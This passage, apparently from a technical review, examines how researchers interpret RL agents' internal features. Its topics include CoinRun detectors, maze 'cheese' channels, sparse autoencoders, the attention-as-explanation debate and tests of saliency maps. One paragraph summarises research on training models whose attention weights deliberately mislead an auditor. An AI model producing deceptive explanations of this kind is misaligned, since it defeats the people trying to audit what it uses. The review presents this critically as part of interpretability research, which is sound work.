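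The next step, non-negative matrix factorisation, looks for channels that tend to contribute together. It starts from a table of attributions with a column for each channel and two rows for each position on each screen, one for positive attributions and one for negative. It approximates each row as a sum of a few fixed patterns with non-negative weights. Most patterns were close to a single channel, so the method mainly picked out the channels that mattered most.

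Hilton and colleagues labelled one of four patterns as buzzsaws, one as coins and one as enemies moving left. The fourth responded to both enemies moving right and the agent. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background falsely activated the coin detector and raised the value estimate from 95% to 98% for one step. In another false detection, the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw detector, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%.

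The team then edited the weights so that the next layer could no longer receive a chosen pattern. They tested each agent on 10,000 levels and counted what caused its failures:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

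The edits mostly affected the intended objects. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the rise in failures from right-moving enemies in the last row. The buzzsaw edit didn't make the agent fully blind to buzzsaws. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit raised buzzsaw failures by about 39% as much, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

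### More varied levels, more readable features

Hilton and colleagues suspected that readable features depend on varied training. They trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels, and two researchers independently judged whether each agent's features were interpretable. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
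| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. An agent trained on only 100 levels can memorise them, and one such agent seemed to use background objects to work out how far it was from the end. Memorising is harder with thousands of levels, and a coin detector becomes useful because it works in every level.

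The trend is large, but the judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven.

The hypothesis concerns variety at a particular level of abstraction, so it allows for readable detectors in Atari games even though most of them don't generate random levels. The maze in Ms. Pac-Man stays the same, but the ghosts move through it in many combinations. An agent may therefore develop a general ghost detector and still memorise the walls.

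### Steering an agent through its cheese channels

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an actor-critic agent with 15 convolutional layers. The agent had been trained to reach a piece of cheese in random mazes, where the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. Whether it would reach the cheese could be predicted with 82.4% accuracy from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes to them split. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate.

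A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 whose positive activations tracked the cheese's location. To test these 11, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely action where the routes split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but something else about the maze also affects them.

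They could also steer the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent then often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze, though they couldn't send it everywhere. To measure their control, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the direct route to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. A constant probability of 0.647 per step would give a 1.3% chance of completing a ten-step route without straying, and 0.695 would give 2.6%. An agent that strays can still arrive later, so these percentages understate how well the agent could be steered.

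Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also locate cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't capture. The team also recorded how adding cheese to a maze changed the layer's activations. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. A more cautious description is that the channels represent the cheese's location and later layers determine whether the agent goes there. This would explain why the agent sometimes does not go to an edited location, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese.

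It isn't clear how common such channels are. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is a follow-up on a smaller network that collects keys in the game Heist. It calls replication in other environments and architectures the most critical future work. Channels can also represent things that aren't on the screen. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a recurrent agent for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Each path channel stands for one direction, and a high activation at a location means that the agent will push a box from there in that direction.

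### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

The coin detector in CoinRun also responds to the white square in the top left corner that indicates the agent is moving right at full speed. The fully connected layers can still distinguish the two by position, because coins never appear in the left half of the screen.

A more general reason, according to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), is that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several quantities and each quantity spreads over several numbers. Researchers call this superposition, and call a unit with several unrelated triggers polysemantic.

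For example, suppose two neurons have activations (1, 0) for the player, (0, 1) for an enemy and (0.7, 0.7) for low oxygen. The first neuron responds to both the player and low oxygen, but later layers can still use the pair of activations to tell the three apart, as long as only one is present at a time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate quantities. It is a second network, usually trained after the agent, that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero. *SAEPO* (2026) gives the standard form:

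$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b$$

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

Here x is the layer's activation vector, f is the longer list of features, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. W_enc and W_dec are learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ typically sets negative values to zero. Each feature's direction is a column of W_dec. The first part of the loss L penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the features' sizes, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

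If all directions have length 1, the autoencoder can rebuild (0.7, 0.7) exactly from the low-oxygen feature alone, at a strength of 0.99, or from the player and enemy features at 0.7 each. The penalty is 0.99λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second, so the single feature gives the lower loss. But a player and an enemy that appear together at a strength of 0.7 each produce the same vector, and the autoencoder would then wrongly activate the low-oxygen feature. Such coincidences should be rarer in a layer with hundreds of neurons.

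Some versions fix the number of active features directly. The one in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot policies, has 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 strongest for each activation vector.

### Matching features to concepts in the Game of Hidden Rules

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, report a July 2026 test using the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent puts objects into four buckets and a hidden rule accepts or rejects each move. The test used two shape-based rules that conflict for every shape. A circle, for example, belongs in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent has to work out from rejected moves which rule applies.

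The study shows how well a sparse autoencoder can make a hidden layer readable when the relevant concepts are known. It can't show whether detectors form from pixels without attention, because the agent is a six-layer transformer, which uses attention, and it receives the objects as symbols.

Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the agent's activations at the moments when it chose an object or a bucket. They added a third term to the loss, with a weight of 0.1, which favours features that predict the agent's action scores. They then compared the features with eight concepts, namely the four shapes and four buckets that the agent could choose. A feature's precision for a concept is the share of its active moments in which the concept is present:

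$$\text{Prec}(j,c) = P(c=1 \mid z_j>0)$$

where z_j is the activation of feature j and c is 1 when the concept is present. For each concept, they selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8. Recall, or coverage, is the share of the concept's occurrences in which at least one selected feature is active. Group precision is the share of moments with at least one selected feature active in which the concept is present. They report these averages from 10,000 held-out samples:

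| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

A group can be less precise than any of its members. If two features are each active 100 times and correct 80 times, each has a precision of 0.8. If they are correct on the same 80 occasions but wrong on different ones, the group is active 120 times and correct 80 times, a precision of 0.67.

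Perfect coverage of buckets is therefore less impressive than it looks. If the agent uses each bucket for a quarter of its moves, a group with full coverage and a precision of 0.513 is active in about 49% of all decisions. The bucket is also part of the action the agent is about to take, and the extra loss term favours features that predict actions.

Some individual features are easier to interpret. One is most active when the agent starts a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. This is consistent with an agent that tries one rule first and switches if the move fails. Features like this detect a step in a strategy rather than an object. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules are closely related and that grouping features can hide redundancy.

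### Modules that training encourages

Designers can also push a network towards separate parts during training. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave every neuron a position on a plane and penalised long connections:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc}\sum \log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

The sum runs over all connections, where w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and d_s adjusts how much distance counts relative to weight size. During training, the program also swapped neurons within a layer when this lowered the penalty. As a result, neurons that work together end up close together, and weak long connections tend to disappear.

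The agents were small networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons that received the coordinates of objects in simple grid worlds. The networks split into modules that each controlled movement along one axis. Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting its parameters to −50. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another. The separation was weaker in a network with a smaller penalty, where disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

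At the point where modules appeared, returns had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in two environments and by 0.8% in a third. The modules also aren't feature detectors, since a module for vertical movement can use the vertical positions of both goals and obstacles. A network can therefore specialise by action without a separate part for each kind of object.

In Pong, the same method produced one module, which depended strongly on the opponent's position. Blüml and colleagues found this shortcut in their Pong agents too, and here it was visible in the network's connections.

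### What an attention map adds

The submarine, coin and cheese channels all formed in networks without an attention module. Even in region-sensitive Rainbow, the ordinary layers must do much of the detecting, because an attention map can't follow the player unless the 64 numbers in each cell already distinguish the player from other things.

Attention mainly helps by giving researchers fewer and more convenient units to examine. Region-sensitive Rainbow has two maps, each with a known place in the computation, whereas Mini and colleagues had to look through 128 channels. Searching many channels is also more likely to turn up one that seems to follow an object by chance, so a match found this way needs testing on new screens. But an attention map still doesn't show what the later layers use.

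Other design choices can also make units easier to interpret. Hilton and colleagues found that using five convolutional layers instead of 12 concentrated the object detectors in one layer. None of these studies compared the channels of the same agent trained with and without an attention module, so it is unclear whether attention also makes the detectors themselves more selective.

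## Testing whether the agent uses what a detector finds

An attention map can follow an object closely even if the later layers don't use the object, or use it only to shift every Q-value by the same amount. For example, an approaching enemy might lower the Q-value of moving left from 5.0 to 4.0 and the Q-value of moving right from 4.6 to 3.6. The Q-values reflect the danger, but the agent moves left whether or not the enemy is there.

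The object may also move together with whatever the agent relies on. In Pong, the game keeps the opponent's paddle level with the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that their heights were 99.6% correlated over 100,000 frames of random play, so a DQN could play well by following either one. When researchers hid the opponent from a trained DQN agent, it could no longer return the ball. The agents of Blüml and colleagues failed in a similar way when the opponent's paddle stopped moving. Importance maps of trained DQN agents mark the ball and both paddles, and *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) warns that such a map can lead outside reviewers to believe that the agent understands how to beat its opponent.

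Saliency maps can also highlight things that a good player doesn't need. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the maps of a Pong agent highlighted the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. The researchers used these maps to choose which parts of the screen to hide from a new agent, and they report that this agent tracked only the ball.

### Seventeen untested claims about region-sensitive Rainbow

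Three of the 46 claims surveyed by Atrey and colleagues (7%) had experimental support. Two of them rested on Annasamy and Sycara's experiments with the extra pellet and the inverted formation. The third was about an agent playing Seaquest. Generated images suggested that it had not learned to surface when oxygen was low. When researchers let it play several games, they found that it died mostly of suffocation.

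Of the 46 claims, 17 are about region-sensitive Rainbow, more than any other agent in the survey. Seven concern Enduro, seven Ms. Pac-Man and three Frostbite. Two examples are that the agent prepares for a new race at dawn and that one map predicts where Ms. Pac-Man will leave a tunnel. All but one of the 17 offer an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and Atrey and colleagues found no experiment supporting any of them.

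The survey also marks all six claims from *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* as untested, but it doesn't list that paper's pasted-fish experiment, which tested whether an agent reacts to something it attends to.

### From a picture to a changed game

Atrey and colleagues propose a way to test such claims. A researcher first writes the claim in a fixed form that names the salient objects, the learned representation and the behaviour. The researcher then changes the game in a way that should leave the relevant concept intact, and predicts the new saliency map. A trained network's weights no longer change, so if the network has learned to recognise tunnels in Breakout's wall, a tunnel in a new place should be about as salient as the old one.

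They distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as a blur, alters the pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving change, such as mirroring the wall of bricks, alters the state of the game but keeps the concept. A "fat-hand" change also alters other things that matter. For instance, teleporting the player changes its distance to every enemy at once, so the researcher can't tell which change the agent reacted to.

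To make these changes, they used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set object positions directly. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar and measured the average saliency in a box around each object, using the gradient, perturbation and object methods.

The Breakout test examined the well-known claim that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The tunnel was highly salient in the original frame, but its saliency depended heavily on location. It fell when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and rose when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern.

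This is good evidence against a general tunnel detector. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the agent recognises tunnels only where it usually digs them, since the fully connected layer has separate weights for each location. The test also measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it did not settle the part of the claim about behaviour.

In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, possibly because the agent used it to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at the same intervals, fixed it at one value, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran 50 samples of each alteration for 1,000 steps.

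All four changes lowered the agent's reward, usually because it died early, but by different amounts. The saliency of the score stayed close to its original course throughout. With the object method, the change in saliency had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.27 with the change in reward. (The text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but the paper's own table gives very small p-values for three of the four. Their small size is what matters here.)

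The agent's play did depend on the score display, as the saliency map suggested, but the map couldn't show how. The drop in reward doesn't confirm that the agent had memorised a route either. A score that starts at 3,000 or jumps at random is unlike anything in training, and the unfamiliar digits might disturb the network for other reasons.

The last case study tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. The researchers recorded saliency and distance over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer and farther away. With the object method, the correlations after these moves were between −0.06 and 0.04, so distance itself had almost no effect on saliency.

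The researchers report no correlation for the perturbation method either, but their appendix shows weak correlations for all five enemies during normal play, from −0.19 to −0.32, with nearer enemies slightly more salient. When they moved the enemies, only one of the five showed a clear relationship, at −0.13. Something else, such as the places where enemies usually come close, may have produced part of the original pattern. The tests with moved enemies also had fewer measurements, which makes a weak effect harder to detect. The researchers did not measure whether the agent avoided the enemies.

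Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but can't establish explanations. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) argues that it is still impossible to confirm that a heatmap shows a deep network's true reason for an action, because that reason is unknown. It notes that the researchers who introduced the blurring method for Atari agents verified their maps in only one case, where they had inserted the decisive feature themselves.

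### Do attention weights explain a decision?

Researchers who study language models have disputed whether attention weights explain a network's predictions, even though the network itself applies those weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined networks that read a text, assign a weight to each word and combine the results into a prediction. They argued that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

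Jain and Wallace found that attention weights don't reliably agree with gradients about which words matter, and that changing the weights doesn't reliably change the prediction. On film reviews, the weights of a recurrent network had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the gradients, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words and left everything else unchanged, the prediction often barely changed. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with the same prediction. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for it.

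Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the alternative weights came from outside the network. A trained component computes the real weights, but the search replaced its output separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce such weights. They add that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Film reviews in this data set average 179 words, and the network reduces each review to a single number, so many weightings unsurprisingly give the same result.

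They propose four tests of their own:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. On one news data set, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention had little to explain there.
- They trained eight networks from different seeds, to see how much attention weights vary without any manipulation.
- They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
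- They trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words.

The last test partly supports Jain and Wallace. Adversarial training produced a network with clearly different attention weights that still reached an F1 score of 0.906 on film reviews. But adversarial weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network, which scored only 0.700 with them on the same reviews. The original weights therefore carried information about the words that the alternatives lacked.

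*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) agrees that it is unsurprising to find many attention weightings that give the same prediction, and that nobody would rely on weights the model never produces. But it also describes training models so that their actual weights mislead an auditor. A trained model's attention can therefore look convincing and still be a poor indicator of what the model uses.

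Region-sensitive Rainbow provides evidence for both sides. Its later layers receive only the sum of the two maps, so other pairs with the same sum give identical Q-values, and no search is needed to find them. However, the trained module computes one particular pair. The encoder is also closer to the simple networks for which Jain and Wallace found better agreement, with a correlation of about 0.65 on film reviews when the network encoded each word separately. They suspect that recurrent networks do worse because each word's state can contain information from all the others. A cell in region-sensitive Rainbow draws only on its own 36 × 36 pixels. The agent with four heads has a convolutional memory below its attention, so it is more like the recurrent networks.

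The January 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, by Kadem and Zheng, treats the dispute as largely resolved. It separates plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the network does. It argues that attention maps are a good source of hypotheses, but that only interventions can show they are faithful. The review credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with validating attention by removing heads, although their paper contains no such experiment. The review's conclusion depends more on later work with language models, where some heads with clear patterns were dispensable and some with obscure patterns were critical.

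### Ways to intervene

A researcher can move, remove or recolour an object in the game, as Beylier and colleagues did when they changed the colour of bricks. This tests the whole agent, often on a screen that the game could produce, but it doesn't show which unit carried the information. It also changes the task. If an enemy disappears, a good agent should act differently regardless of its attention maps, so the researcher has to make a specific prediction, for example that the agent will stop moving away from the enemy's former position.

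Suppressing a unit, most simply by setting its output to zero, directly tests whether the agent uses it. Kadem and Zheng point out that zeroing can create activations that never occur in normal operation, so the damage may come from later layers receiving unusual input. Setting the unit to its average output reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A small effect doesn't prove that the agent ignores the unit, because another unit may do the same job, and some attention heads become active only after another head is removed.

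The third method replaces a unit's activity with its activity in another state, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels. If a unit encodes the player's position, inserting its activity from a screen with the player on the left should make the agent act as though the player were on the left. The network produces the inserted values in normal operation, though their combination with the rest of the screen may be new.

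The same logic applies to parts of the input. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes swapping only the 12 inventory entries between an early and a late observation from each of 10,000 episodes, leaving health, terrain and nearby creatures unchanged. The researchers evaluated all four combinations of observation and inventory to separate the effect of the inventory from that of everything else. They also repeated the analysis without the 100 pairs with identical inventories, since a swap there changes nothing.

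### Removing one of two maps

To suppress one softmax map, P₁, in region-sensitive Rainbow, a researcher could remove it and double the other map, P₂. Without the doubling, the total weight would halve and everything that the later layers receive would shrink. (With sigmoid maps, the correct factor differs from screen to screen.) The researcher would then measure the gap g between the Q-values of two actions, because a change that shifts both equally doesn't change the choice between them.

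Doubling P₂ has an effect of its own, so the test needs a comparison. The researcher shuffles the weights of P₁ among the cells, much as Jain and Wallace shuffled weights among words. The resulting random map R is exactly as sharp as P₁ but points elsewhere. The effects of removing each map are then:

$$D(P_1) = |g(P_1+P_2) - g(2P_2)|$$

$$D(R) = |g(R+P_2) - g(2P_2)|$$

In the earlier four-cell example (player, road, enemy and sky), P₁ is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and P₂ is (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1). Suppose each unit of weight on the player's cell adds 2 to the Q-value lead of "left" over "right", each unit on the enemy's cell subtracts 1, and the other cells have no effect. A real network is more complex, so the researcher would rerun its later layers to get the Q-values.

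| Maps in use | Calculation | Lead of "left" over "right" |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ and P₂ | 2 × 0.8 − 0.9 | 0.7 |
| P₂ doubled | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Random map on road and sky, and P₂ | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Removing the player map, P₁, changes the lead by 2.5 and switches the agent from left to right. The random map highlights nothing useful, but removing it still changes the lead by 0.9 because the enemy's weight doubles. Without the comparison, a researcher could mistake that change for evidence that the random map matters. Across all 12 ways of shuffling P₁, the average change is 1.15, so removing the player map has a little more than twice the effect of removing a random one.

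On the real grid of 49 cells, the researcher would repeat this for many screens and shuffles. The receptive fields overlap, so some random maps will still highlight cells that contain the player. Shuffling also breaks up a map that normally covers neighbouring cells, but using P₁ from another randomly chosen screen would preserve that shape. Many changes in the gap will be too small to matter, so it would also help to count how often the preferred action changes and to let the agent play whole games without the map.

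This test can also distinguish the specialised pair from the blended one, in which both maps are (0.4, 0.1, 0.45, 0.05). Because the blended maps are identical, removing one and doubling the other changes nothing, so D(P₁) is zero. A zero therefore means that the map adds nothing to what the other map contributes, not that the agent ignores the player, whose cell still gets a total weight of 0.8. No one appears to have published a test of this kind on region-sensitive Rainbow.

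### Overriding concepts in a Go agent

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, intervened on a network's internal categories thousands of times. The agents play Go on a 7 × 7 board against GnuGo, a standard Go program. An encoder turns each position into a vector of 128 numbers, and a clustering method sorts similar vectors into 64 groups, which Pravetz calls concepts. A new policy then learns to play from only the index of the position's group. The concepts have no names, and the study doesn't establish what any of them detects on the board.

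For each of 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the assigned concept with each of five others. The agent's move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 interventions. The concepts therefore affect the move, but the design made this result almost certain because the concept is the policy's only input. Unless the policy always plays the same move, some replacements must change it. The 69.4% mainly measures how often two concepts lead to different moves. In an ordinary network, where later layers can ignore a unit, the same figure would be much stronger evidence that the agent uses the unit.

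The second experiment removed one concept at a time. Whenever the chosen concept was active, the program played a random legal move. The agent won all its games before the change, and these are its results over 500 games for each concept:

| Concept removed | Share of positions | Win rate | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
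| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 |

C47 was the most common concept, but it mattered far less than C16, which was active half as often, and no more than C29, which was active about a fifth as often. Frequency is a poor guide to importance, which is also a reason not to judge an attention map by how often it highlights an object. However, a random move does little harm in a position where most moves are good, so the drops in performance may reflect how much the choice of move mattered in each group of positions more than how well the concept represents them.

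The win rates also call for caution, because GnuGo is easy to exploit on such a small board. Another agent in the study won 98% of its games with a policy that used a single concept and always chose the same action. According to one figure caption, removing three of the concepts improved the win rate, which is impossible from a baseline of 100%.

The method failed on Breakout. An agent that had earned 15.1 points per life earned 0.3 when it had to play from concepts alone, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes this to the ball's movement. Two frames in the same group can require opposite actions, depending on which way the ball is travelling.

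## Temporal consistency during play

Removing a map, or replacing its output, shows whether the agent uses it on the screens tested. Calling it a "player tracker", for example, also implies that it keeps doing the same job on all the screens in between. Yang and colleagues rely on this consistency when they write that each map illustrates "a distinct line of reasoning" by the agent. If a map jumped between unrelated patterns, its picture on one frame would do little to explain why the agent acted as it did on the next.

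Consistency in region-sensitive Rainbow was judged by eye from selected frames, and no published study appears to have measured it since, for that agent or any other Q-network with attention. The closest measurements are of masks fitted to actor-critic agents and of networks that track objects in video.

### Keeping to an object or keeping to a role

A map can be consistent in the object it tracks or in the role it serves. The player map stays on one object. The other map moves between objects, in Frostbite from ice block to igloo to bear, but it may keep the same role, such as marking the current target.

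Object labels from the game's memory are enough to check the object sense, but the role sense is harder to check because a loose description can fit any behavior of the map. "The thing the character goes to next" covers the ice block and the igloo, but not the bear, which the character has to avoid. "Whatever matters most now" covers all three, but it would also cover a fish or the temperature display.

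A researcher can make a role testable by writing it as a rule that picks one object from the game state without using the map. For Frostbite, the rule could be "the ice block the character lands on next", which a program can find by reading a few frames ahead in the recording. A simpler rule is "the white block nearest the character". The two rules will often pick the same block, so only jumps to a more distant block can show which rule fits the map better.

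### Four measures on one short sequence

In an invented race, a researcher takes 12 samples of two maps and notes which class of object lies under each map's peak:

| Map | Samples 1–6 | Sample 7 | Sample 8 | Samples 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | player | car | player | player |
| B | car | car | car | scoreboard |

Let T be the number of samples and S the number of times the class changes from one sample to the next. Three measures apply to each map separately:

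- The share on the usual class is the fraction of samples in which the peak lies on the map's most frequent class.
- The mean run is T/(S + 1), the average number of samples in an unbroken stretch on one class.
- The switch rate is S/(T − 1).

The fourth measure, mutual information, compares the maps. It is the amount that knowing which map a peak belongs to reveals about the peak's class:

$$I = \sum_{m,c} p(m,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(m,c)}{p(m)\,p(c)}$$

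Here p(m, c) is the share of all 24 peaks that belong to map m and lie on class c. Map A contributes 0.458 for the player and −0.090 for cars. Map B contributes 0.277 for cars and 0.167 for the scoreboard. The total is 0.81 bits. Two equally sampled maps reach the maximum of 1 bit if they never share a class.

| Measure | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the usual class | 11/12 = 92% | 8/12 = 67% |
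| Mean run | 12/3 = 4 samples | 12/2 = 6 samples |
| Switch rate | 2/11 = 18% | 1/11 = 9% |
| Mutual information (both maps together) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

Map A is more plausibly a detector, but map B has longer runs and fewer switches. Map A moves to a car for one sample and then returns, which counts as two switches, while map B's lasting move to the scoreboard counts as one. If the researcher ignores one-sample slips, map A has a single run of 12. For sequences of equal length, the mean run and the switch rate depend only on S, so they always rank the sequences' steadiness in the same order.

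The share and the mutual information ignore the order of the samples. Suppose one map followed the player for the first half of a race and cars for the second, while the other did the reverse. The two maps would never follow the same object at the same time, but their mutual information over the whole race would be zero.

The researcher could score map B on a role by using the rule "cars while at least 14 remain to be passed, the scoreboard after that". If the count reaches 13 at sample 9, the map fits the rule in all 12 samples, although it is on its usual class in only 67% of them. A rule written after watching a map needs to be tested on new races. Setting the game's counter to 13 early in a race would also separate the effect of the number from the effect of the time of day.

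### Neighbouring inputs share three frames out of four

If a DQN's input at one decision contains frames 1 to 4, its input at the next contains frames 2 to 5. Consecutive maps therefore tend to look alike even if the map is erratic over longer periods. Inputs four decisions apart share no frames. If each action is repeated for four game frames, four decisions take 16 game frames, or about 0.27 seconds at 60 frames a second. If the samples in the example were four decisions apart, map A's mean run would last about 1.1 seconds and map B's about 1.6 seconds.

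Two consecutive inputs that share three frames can still produce different maps, because each shared frame moves one place back in the stack, where the first convolution applies different weights to it. The newest frame, which the earlier input lacks, may also matter most. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, masked parts of selected frames in the input of a trained actor-critic agent. Masking the newest frame lowered the agent's score, while masking any one of the older three had no obvious effect. The agent's performance nearly collapsed when they masked the newest three frames, but not when they masked the oldest three.

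These results concern the agent's play, not an attention map. The standard agent in that study also has a recurrent memory, which can carry information across any number of decisions, so its internal states are never fully independent, however far apart they are. The same applies to Mott and colleagues' agent with four attention heads, whose queries come from a memory.

Even when two inputs share no frames, a car is often in nearly the same place a quarter of a second later. Measuring agreement at gaps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 decisions, and how far the objects move in each gap, would show how much of the agreement comes from slow movement.

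### A frozen map can look like a tracker

In region-sensitive Rainbow, the receptive field of a cell in the middle column runs from about pixel 24 to pixel 59. If a car 8 pixels wide steers only between pixels 28 and 56, it never leaves that field. A map whose peak always stayed at that cell would count as "on the car" in every frame, with a share of 100% and no switches.

George found attention maps that barely moved during play. In the rebuilt four-headed agent, attention sometimes covered the car or the scoreboard in Enduro, but the brightest regions mostly stayed in place. In the version with a transformer memory, most maps also responded little to events on the screen, though one head in Pong shifted its attention towards the ball. These are judgements by eye, without a measure of movement.

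Saliency maps of the rebuilt agent's policy, made by blurring the screen, highlighted oncoming cars and the curve of the road. An agent can therefore respond to moving objects even when its attention map stays still. The later layers receive the contents of the weighted cells, and those contents can change while the weights stay the same.

A direct check is to compare the map's movement with the object's. The peak can only jump between cells whose fields are 8 pixels apart, so the average position of a softmax map's weight is more sensitive:

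$$\bar{x}_t = \sum_i P_{i,t}\,x_i$$

P_{i,t} is the weight of cell i in sample t, and x_i is the horizontal centre of that cell's field. The researcher averages x_i across cells, weighted by P_{i,t}, and correlates the change in this average between samples with the change in the object's position. A tracker should give a clearly positive correlation, while a frozen map gives none because its average doesn't change. The check needs stretches of play in which the object moves far enough to cross several fields.

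Correlated movement can still mislead when two objects move together, as the ball and the opponent's paddle do in Pong. Shifting one sprite alone avoids this problem. On a plain background, shifting a sprite by 8 pixels in all four frames should move its response in region-sensitive Rainbow by exactly one cell. This edit is easiest on the shrunken frames, because 8 pixels there correspond to about 15.2 columns of the original screen.

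Attention over past frames can also be frozen. In one of George's Pong agents, the peak of attention moved back through the stored frames as play went on, as expected if an attention head stays on one past event. In another agent, which attended to space and time jointly, the peaks stayed a constant distance behind the present. George suspects that this agent looked up frames at a fixed delay, regardless of what they contained.

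### Large objects and slow games

A peak placed at random will often land on a class that fills much of the screen. As with hit rates on single frames, pairing the maps with object positions from other moments corrects for this, but measures of runs require a different kind of shuffle. Putting map B's 12 labels in random order would give 6.3 runs on average, with a mean length of about 1.9 samples. Map B's actual mean run is 6 samples, but almost any map would exceed 1.9 in a game that changes slowly.

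A fairer comparison keeps both sequences in order and shifts the whole sequence of maps against the object positions, for example by 30 seconds. The maps then move as smoothly as before but no longer match the game. The share on a class can be corrected for what remains:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{shifted}}{1 - \text{shifted}}$$

Suppose shifting lowers map A's share on the player from 92% to 30%, but lowers map B's share on cars only from 67% to 55%, because cars fill much of the road. The corrected shares are 0.89 for map A and 0.27 for map B. Most of map B's share on cars would then come from its position on the road. A researcher should average over many different shifts, since one shift may happen to align two similar stretches of the race.

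### Can a map without coordinates hold a place?

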